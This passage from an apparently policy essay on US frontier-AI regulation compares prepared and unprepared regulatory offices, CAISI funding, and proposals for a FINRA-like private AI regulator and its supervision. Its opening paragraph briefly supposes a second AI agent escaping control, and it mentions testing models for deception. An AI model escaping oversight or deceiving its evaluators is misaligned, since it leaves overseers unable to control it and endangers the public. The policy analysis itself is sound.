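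The prepared office is 281 days ahead on both rules. It would meet a one-year deadline for the safety rule, and it could meet a 180-day deadline by issuing an interim final rule on day 108. But this head start could matter most before any rule appears. If a second agent escaped on day 200, the unprepared office would be receiving reports that none of its staff could interpret, while the prepared office could test the model that week and advise whoever held the emergency power.

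These assumptions favor preparation in some ways. If the law differed so much from the drafts that the prepared office had to start again, its lead on the safety rule would shrink to 221 days. An unprepared office might borrow testers from CAISI on the first day, which would help a great deal if CAISI still had them. But the calendar gives both offices the same 90 days to judge their first auditor, even though DHS's trouble with chemical plants suggests beginners would need much longer.

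Running an equipped CAISI for three years would cost about $207 million more than running it at its 2026 budget. Whether nine months is worth that much depends partly on how likely a second serious incident is during that time, which nobody can estimate well. But the money would also pay for three years of test results for the government and more competent rules.

Even the prepared office spends 216 days on White House reviews and public comment. Some people would avoid that delay by giving the job to a private body.

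### A brokers' regulator for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who must join and fund it. The SEC supervises it. On July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, and the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks grew.

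Demis Hassabis wanted the AI watchdog he proposed running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic head Dario Amodei preferred a government agency like the FAA, with the power to block unsafe models. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella was among those who endorsed Hassabis's idea, Fortune (2026) reported.

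In July the administration was also considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but it stalled because it lacked enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even without the order, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively plan a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" with no government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but its enforcement powers were still unclear in September.

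*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) makes the fullest case for a supervised private regulator. Such a body could pay engineers about $1 million a year and write rules faster than an agency. A fee on companies that sell computing power would fund it, so it would not depend on Congress for money each year or on any one developer. Congress could give an agency the same advantages, but Thomas argues that it never has.

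He also argues that a private body would be more politically independent. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Any federal AI regulator would therefore answer to the White House, but the president could not fire the board of a private body. The removal of CAISI's director within four days makes that a serious advantage.

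The main worry is that companies would control the body they paid for. To prevent this, Thomas proposes a board with two or three more independent members than industry members. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. But FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times. If the blog is right, the model for the proposal may lose that safeguard. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, concludes that such bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight.

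*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to the credit-rating agencies, whose clients paid for their own ratings before the 2008 crisis. It suggests that this kind of body could still work if AI companies paid only for shared testing tools and the money for standards came from neutral sources. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger FINRA never faced.

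Gadinis would rather copy the way accounting standards are set. The international body that writes them began in 1973 as an organization of the accounting profession. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, it became a full-time board whose members had to give up their ties to firms. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require. But the change to an independent board took 28 years, and AI companies are unlikely to accept such a change without similar pressure from a regulator.

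A private rule-making body would still need a capable government office to supervise it. The courts do not let private rules bind an industry without government approval, a limit that goes back to cases like the 1935 ruling that ended the industrial codes. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, with power to reject rules, demand new ones, hear appeals and punish the private body for failing to enforce its rules. Supervision takes as much expertise as writing the rules, and these powers need a statute. Until one passes, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among the developers, CAISI could approve its testing guidelines, and agencies could buy only from companies that followed them.

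The body the companies are planning has no such supervisor. It could produce useful tests, and it could probably pay for better engineers than CAISI can. But if it starts work before CAISI has grown, the government will have few people able to tell whether its standards are strict enough. The NRA was in the same position when the textile manufacturers brought it their code.
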